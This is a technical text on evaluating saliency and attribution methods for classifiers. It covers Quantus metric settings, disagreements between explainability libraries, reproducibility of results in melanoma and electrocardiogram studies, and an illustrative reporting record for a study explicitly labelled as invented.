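According to Quantus's description, its ROAD metric measures the classifier's accuracy over a set of images at each removal level, so the number of images limits its precision. With the 24 images in the documentation's introductory example, one changed prediction moves accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A difference of that size between two saliency methods would be very weak evidence that one is better.

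### Setting up the stability and randomization tests

The noise level matters most for max-sensitivity. Quantus calls it `lower_bound` and sets it to 0.2 by default, but how much this changes the image depends on preprocessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.2 corresponds to about 51 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which a person would easily see. ImageNet preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.225, so 0.2 then corresponds to about 11 levels.

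The documentation is also inconsistent about the kind of noise. It lists Gaussian noise as the default for max-sensitivity, while Quantus uses uniform noise for the closely related average sensitivity. For max-sensitivity, rescaling the maps is off by default in the function's signature but on by default in the description below it. A tester should set all of these explicitly. Another scoring library, attribench, has no default for the noise radius or the number of copies, so its users have to choose both.

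By default, max-sensitivity also keeps altered images whose predicted class has changed. Setting `return_nan_when_prediction_changes` to true makes the metric return "not a number" in that case. An ordinary average fails if even one value is missing, so the tester should average only the remaining values and report how many images dropped out.

This test is much slower for some methods than for others. With the default of 200 altered copies, a gradient map needs 200 extra gradient computations per image, while Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 10,000.

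The result of the randomization test depends most on which layers lose their trained weights. Quantus can randomize layers cumulatively or one at a time. Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* is a similar test that, by default, randomizes the top 25% of the layers, starting at the output. This mainly tests whether a map responds to the later layers, so the tester should also randomize the whole network.

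### Running the tests and reading the output

Each test returns a list with one entry per image. The entry is a number for max-sensitivity and a curve for pixel flipping, unless the user asks for the area under the curve. The function `quantus.evaluate` runs several metrics on several methods and averages the results into one number for each pair of metric and method. It treats each setting of a metric as a separate metric, so a tester can enter the removal test twice, filling the removed pixels once with black and once with the mean, and compare how the methods rank.

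One example in the Quantus documentation assigns the same placeholder function to both "Saliency" and "IntegratedGradients", so anyone who kept one function for both would score one method twice under two names. The example call to `quantus.evaluate` also turns off the softmax. Pixel flipping and region perturbation use softmax scores by default, so copying this call makes them track logits instead.

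Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* shows what real output looks like. The saved version, from December 2022, uses a ResNet-18 network and a small sample of ImageNet photographs. The faithfulness correlations for Integrated Gradients range from −0.22 to 0.22, with an average of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each correlation comes from 100 random sets of pixels. If the maps had no relation at all to the output, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about

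$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100 - 1}} \approx 0.10$$

These scores therefore give no evidence that the maps are faithful. They are also only weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, because each set covers just 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels (0.4%), and blacking out so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the output.

The region perturbation results suggest a further problem, because many of the values are below $10^{-8}$ and some are around $10^{-14}$. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so differences this small can arise only between very small probabilities. The network must therefore have given the tracked class almost no chance on many of the images, even before the program removed anything. This is implausible for a trained ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs with the right labels. The labels may not have matched the network's class numbering,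 or something may have gone wrong in preprocessing. Printing the starting probability for each image would expose such an error before any scores are computed.

The number of images is inconsistent too. The tutorial reports loading 17 images but then prints 20 faithfulness correlations and 21 region perturbation curves for each method, so its saved results evidently come from different batches. None of this undermines the metrics, since the tutorial is there to demonstrate the commands, but the library ran without stopping and returned plausible-looking lists.

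Testers also need to check whether a higher or lower score is better. Quantus labels both pixel flipping and region perturbation as metrics for which lower is better. This is right for pixel flipping, which returns the class score after each removal, but the region perturbation values in the tutorial look like drops in the score. On one image, the values for the gradient map rise to about $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ and level off, as drops do once almost none of the original probability remains. If they are drops, a higher value is better when the most relevant patches are removed first, and a tester who trusted the label would choose the worse method. Scoring a few images with an obviously good ranking and its reverse would show whether higher or lower is better in the installed version.

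### What the common interface fixes and what it leaves to the user

Quantus metrics all receive data in the same way. The user passes the classifier, images, classes and maps as separate arguments, and the same call works for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The user sets the parameters that define a metric, such as the fill, when creating it, and those that concern the classifier or the maps, such as the choice between softmax scores and logits, when running it. Parameter names such as `perturb_baseline` and `normalise` mean the same thing throughout the library.

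The library also preprocesses maps in a fixed order. It first rescales them, if the user requests it, and then takes absolute values. This order can affect how pixels rank. Suppose a map has scores of 4, 1 and −2. Dividing by the largest score gives 1, 0.25 and −0.5, so the third pixel ranks second after absolute values are taken. Scaling positive and negative scores separately gives 1, 0.25 and −1, so the third pixel ties for first. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, version 0.3.0 made the first kind of scaling the default because the old default treated positive and negative scores differently.

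The interface also helps prevent some mistakes. Since version 0.2.0, it has required explicit arguments, so a misspelled parameter causes an error instead of silently leaving the default in place. Each metric prints a warning that names its most influential settings. For faithfulness correlation, these are the fill, the size of the pixel sets and the number of sets. Users can switch the warnings off, which is convenient in a long run. The command `get_params` lists a metric's parameters, and its output belongs in the published results.

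The user still has to choose the metrics, fills and noise levels, and decide what a score means. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend reading the paper that introduced each metric, varying its settings and scoring a random map as a control. For pixel flipping, the control can be an array of random numbers. The stability and randomization tests compute new maps, so their control must be a function that returns random numbers. Region perturbation also has a built-in random removal order.

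The guidelines also advise users to make sure that the classifier is well trained, because a poorly behaving one will have "useless explanations". This advice suits someone comparing saliency methods in general, but it suits an engineer less well if they are trying to find out why a classifier performs badly and need faithful maps of that classifier. The engineer can still run the tests, but should compare the scores with random controls on the same network.

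## What shared code makes reproducible and what it leaves open

A saliency result can be reproducible in three senses. Another person can rerun the original code and get the same number, compute the same map with a different library, or change a reasonable setting and still reach the same conclusion. Shared packages such as Captum and Quantus make exact reruns much easier. But an exact rerun doesn't show whether another library would produce the same map, or whether the conclusion depends on a setting such as the colour used to replace removed pixels.

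### Rerunning the same code

Rerunning an evaluation can give exactly the same results, as Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They studied classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up images of skin lesions. They scored medical concepts, such as irregular pigmentation, rather than pixels. To do this, they used a generative model to make images that showed more or less of a concept and recorded how the melanoma logit changed. When they scored ten classifiers a second time, all 280 results were identical to the last digit.

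Reproducing results this precisely requires fixed seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator, so that each run uses the same noise. It also requires the same trained weights, images and software, and often the same kind of processor. Rahman and colleagues published their code, result tables and the scripts that rebuild their main figures. They left out the trained networks and per-image scores because of their size, but offer them on request. An outsider can redraw the main figures from the published files, but has to request the missing files or retrain the networks before repeating the measurements.

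Rerunning shared code also repeats any errors in it. Part of the melanoma study used Captum 0.9.0 to train small linear classifiers that separate images showing a concept from random images. Captum reported an average accuracy of exactly 0.500 over 2,080 of these classifiers, and also reported 0.5 for a toy example in which the two groups were perfectly separable. The code picked the largest entry from a list with only one entry, so it predicted the same class every time, and any rerun would have given the same wrong accuracy. The toy example exposed the fault because its correct answer was obvious, much as hand-set networks exposed the DeepLIFT error described earlier. The fault did not affect the concept scores, and the current version of Captum handles this case.

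### One method in two libraries

*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) compared maps of the same method from two packages, TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2, which calls Zennit. The data were electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, rather than images. The classifier, a convolutional network, distinguished healthy recordings from those with right bundle branch block, a fault in how the signal travels through the heart, with 97% accuracy.

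Peter and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients in both packages with the same all-zero baseline and 50 steps. Over 443 recordings, the rank correlation between the two maps averaged −0.14 and never exceeded 0.5. The highest-scoring 5% of points in each map had an average intersection over union of 0.26, which means that the two sets shared about 41% of their points. Two random sets of that size would share about 5%.

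In Peter and colleagues' example, only the Zennit-based map marked the M-shaped wave that cardiologists associate with the condition. This makes the map more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

The plain gradient, occlusion, deconvolution and feature ablation (which replaces input features and records the change in output) gave identical maps in both packages once the parameters matched. Peter and colleagues caution that five methods are too few to show how common such differences are.

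They don't identify the cause of the disagreement. One package may have kept the signs of the scores while the other took absolute values. If four points score 4, 1, −2 and −5, for example, their absolute values have a rank correlation of −0.4 with the original scores, although one point ranks in the top two under both scorings. This resembles the electrocardiogram result, but confirming the explanation would require the raw output of both packages.

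### Differences between libraries on image networks

The closest published comparison for image networks appears to be in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). The paper compared attribution maps from innsight, an R package, with those from five Python packages on 1,600 small networks, including convolutional networks with the pooling layers common in image classifiers. The networks were untrained and their inputs were random numbers, so the test shows whether the packages do the same arithmetic, but not how much any differences would matter for a photograph.

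Most results agreed to within one millionth. The main exceptions had specific causes:

| Method | Package that differed from innsight | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | deeplift | It samples the gradient in the middle of each step along the path, not at the end |
| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines) | shap | It treats max pooling differently when comparing the input with the baseline |
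| LRP with the α-β rule (which weights positive and negative contributions separately) | iNNvestigate | It splits a layer's biases into positive and negative parts differently |

For $f(x) = x^2$ with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, the correct Integrated Gradients score is 1. With 50 steps, sampling at the end of each step gives 1.02, and sampling at the middle gives 1.00. The difference shrinks as the number of steps grows, so it can't explain a negative rank correlation on a well-behaved function.

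Captum and Zennit both matched innsight on Integrated Gradients, so the disagreement on electrocardiograms probably came from the packages built around those libraries, their settings or a software version rather than from the basic formula. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) also rebuilt the introductory examples of several libraries, including Captum, in a new package and checked that the results were consistent. But these examples are simple, and disagreements are more likely with unusual layers or settings.

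Two libraries may also use the same name for different methods. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), which introduced Zennit, reported that Captum then supported only one LRP rule, LRP-ε. Zennit let users assign different rules to different layers and could restructure a network so that those rules would work. "LRP" in a paper from that time could therefore refer to different calculations. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of explanations for image classifiers, avoids this ambiguity by naming two variants, LRP-ε from Captum and LRP-αβ from Zennit.

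Before anyone concludes that two methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and use the same baseline. The tester should then compare each method with a slower, more precise run to measure its approximation error. The same checks work for two implementations of one method.

A linear function provides another quick check. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients must return $(2, -3)$. A program that returns $(2, 3)$ has taken absolute values, and one that returns $(0.67, -1)$ has rescaled the map.

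### Metrics and concept scores in two versions

Peter and colleagues could compare only ROC-AUC across packages, because no other metric had independent implementations. ROC-AUC measures how well a map's scores separate the points in a marked region from the rest. Quantus and another package, time_interpret, gave consistent values. A third package takes its metrics from Quantus, so agreement between those two would have been no evidence that either was right.

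ROC-AUC leaves programmers few choices, since it needs no fill value, noise or altered network. Agreement between implementations of ROC-AUC is therefore weak evidence that implementations of pixel flipping or max-sensitivity also agree. Peter and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Le and colleagues, which found that metric scores can differ substantially between implementations.

In the melanoma study, two versions of TCAV, a concept-based method, gave different results. TCAV finds a direction in a network's internal features that separates images showing a concept from random images. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. Rahman and colleagues tested the method on control classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept. Their own version identified the concept in 11 of 16 controls. Captum's version, with default settings, failed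 on all three controls tested. Across the classifiers tested with both versions, the average rank correlation between their results was 0.41.

The settings also differed, so the disagreement doesn't show that Captum's code was wrong. Rahman and colleagues' version averaged the features over the image and used two layers of each network, while the Captum runs used unaveraged features from only the later layer. In two of the three network types, only averaging and a linear classifier head follow that layer, so the gradient is the same for every image. A step in the concept's direction then raises the class score for all images or for none, and TCAV can return only 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues' version had the same limitation at that layer, so the choice of layer explains at least part of the difference.

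### Reaching the same conclusion with other settings

In the *Quantus* paper, Hedström and colleagues show that one setting can change which method appears best. They compared four gradient-based methods on ImageNet, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, using a faithfulness test that removes pixels. The ranking changed when they changed only the value that replaced the removed pixels. Rerunning published code with the same value would reproduce the same ranking, so the problem would stay hidden unless someone changed that value. They report this result in a single figure, which doesn't show how often such changes happen.

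A conclusion may also depend on the particular trained classifier. Rahman and colleagues initially found that the concepts of irregular pigmentation and regression structures (areas where a lesion has partly faded) raised the melanoma score in classifiers trained on one dataset. They then trained more classifiers with new seeds and on a second dataset. The pigmentation effect appeared in all 15 classifiers from the first dataset and all six from the second, but the regression effect was clearly positive in only one of those six. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced both effects equally well.

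In the same experiment, the 95% interval for the pigmentation effect in a single classifier extended about 0.72 logits either side of the average, but it covered only variation between generated images. Retraining a network of the same design with another seed also changed the effect, with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits. A tester who reports only the spread across images therefore leaves out an uncertainty that may be just as large.

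Rahman and colleagues wrote their decision rules into the code before each test to avoid choosing flattering criteria afterwards. For the later rules, they also printed a fingerprint, a short string computed from the rules' text. The fingerprint changes if anyone edits a word. They acknowledge that it identifies the text but doesn't prove when they wrote it. Depositing the rules with a registry that records the date would provide that proof. They also reported that their audit failed its first rule, which gives readers some reason to trust the later passes.

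### When defaults become conventions

Researchers often run saliency methods with a library's default settings. Zhou and colleagues did so for LIME and SHAP in their watermark experiments, and *Feature salience* used Captum's defaults. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) took most of its methods from iNNvestigate, did not systematically search for better settings, and refers readers to a source file for the values. Using defaults helps keep researchers from tuning the settings until a favoured method wins.

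A default can become a standard that nobody has examined. If 20 studies fill removed pixels with black because their software does, their agreement is no evidence that the result would hold with another fill. Published examples can also spread such choices. The short code sample in the *Quantus* paper uses black fill and absolute values, and a new user will probably copy both.

Defaults can also conflict with published advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many gradient implementations use an all-zero baseline, but calls this baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. That criticism is too broad, because with some preprocessing an all-zero baseline already represents the average image. A paper that reports a "zero baseline" without explaining its preprocessing therefore doesn't fully specify the baseline.

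Private code has defaults too, but only public code lets outsiders see them and find the cause of an odd result. The innsight comparison traced the difference in Integrated Gradients to a particular line of another package, and Rahman and colleagues found the fault in Captum.

This argument works better for bugs than for conventions. Developers can fix a reported bug because there is a correct behaviour to restore. But a fill colour has no single correct value, and changing the default would make new scores hard to compare with old ones, so a poor convention may last for years even when everyone can see it. Visible defaults are still preferable to private code, provided that papers state the actual values. For example, *Feature salience* gives α = 2 and β = −1 for LRP-αβ, so its description will remain accurate if Zennit's defaults change.

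### A filled-in record for an imagined study

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Under the checklist, a study would report the classifier and the output explained, the features and display settings, the baseline, how an absent feature is defined, and the path or sampling scheme. It would also report which axioms the method satisfies, the precision of the calculation and the seeds used, the result of a randomization test, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and the method's known weaknesses.

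The checklist's own example for an image classifier is specific in places. It uses Integrated Gradients, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, to explain the logit of a ResNet-50, and estimates the integration error at below 1%. But it then gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the score of a random ranking, the number of images or the spread of scores across them, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. The checklist recommends Quantus for computing the scores but has no separate item for software versions.

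The record below reorders the checklist and fills these gaps. The study and its results are invented. In it, a conservation team has a classifier for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and wants to choose between two saliency methods.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does removing the regions that Integrated Gradients ranks highest affect the classifier more than removing those that the plain gradient ranks highest? |
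| Classifier | ResNet-50, 12 species, 91% accuracy on 2,000 test photographs; images of 224 by 224 pixels with ImageNet preprocessing; weights file published with its fingerprint |
| Target output | Logit of the predicted class, for the maps and the removal test |
| Method settings | Integrated Gradients: baseline is a copy of the photograph blurred by 30 pixels, straight path, 200 steps, scores add up to within 1% of the change in logit. Gradient: no further settings. Both: signs kept, colour channels summed |
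| Fill | Interpolation from neighbouring pixels; whole test repeated with the mean colour |
| Metrics | Main: symmetric relevance gain (SRG), removing 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels one at a time. Secondary: max-sensitivity, 50 copies, noise of at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, copies with a changed label discarded |
| Controls | SRG of a random ranking: 0.0. SRG of an edge detector: 0.9. Signed rank correlation with maps from a fully randomized network: below 0.05 for both methods |
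| Seeds | 0 to 4 for random rankings, noise and randomized weights; one trained classifier |
| Software versions | Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.0.1, Captum 0.7.0, Quantus 0.6.0; custom fill function and full list of parameters published |
| Spread across images | 500 photographs. Average SRG with interpolation: 2.1 for Integrated Gradients, 1.4 for the gradient. Difference: 0.7, standard deviation 1.9, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.87. Integrated Gradients higher on 322 photographs. Difference with the mean colour: 0.1, interval −0.07 to 0.27 |

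The team wrote down the question, fills and main metric before computing any scores. The record lists the baseline and the fill separately because someone who read only "blurred baseline" might wrongly assume the removal test used blurring too.

Integrated Gradients scored better than the gradient on average when the program interpolated the missing patches. When the program filled them with the mean colour, the interval for the average difference included zero, so the advantage may depend on the fill. Even with interpolation, the gradient scored at least as well on 178 of the 500 photographs, so the results don't show that Integrated Gradients is more faithful in general.

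The team can also publish the maps. At four bytes per pixel, two maps for each of 500 photographs take up about 200 megabytes. Other people could then try a different fill or removal metric on the same maps without installing the original version of Captum, though they would still need the classifier. If the team retrains the classifier, it will have to repeat the study, because all the scores come from a single training run.
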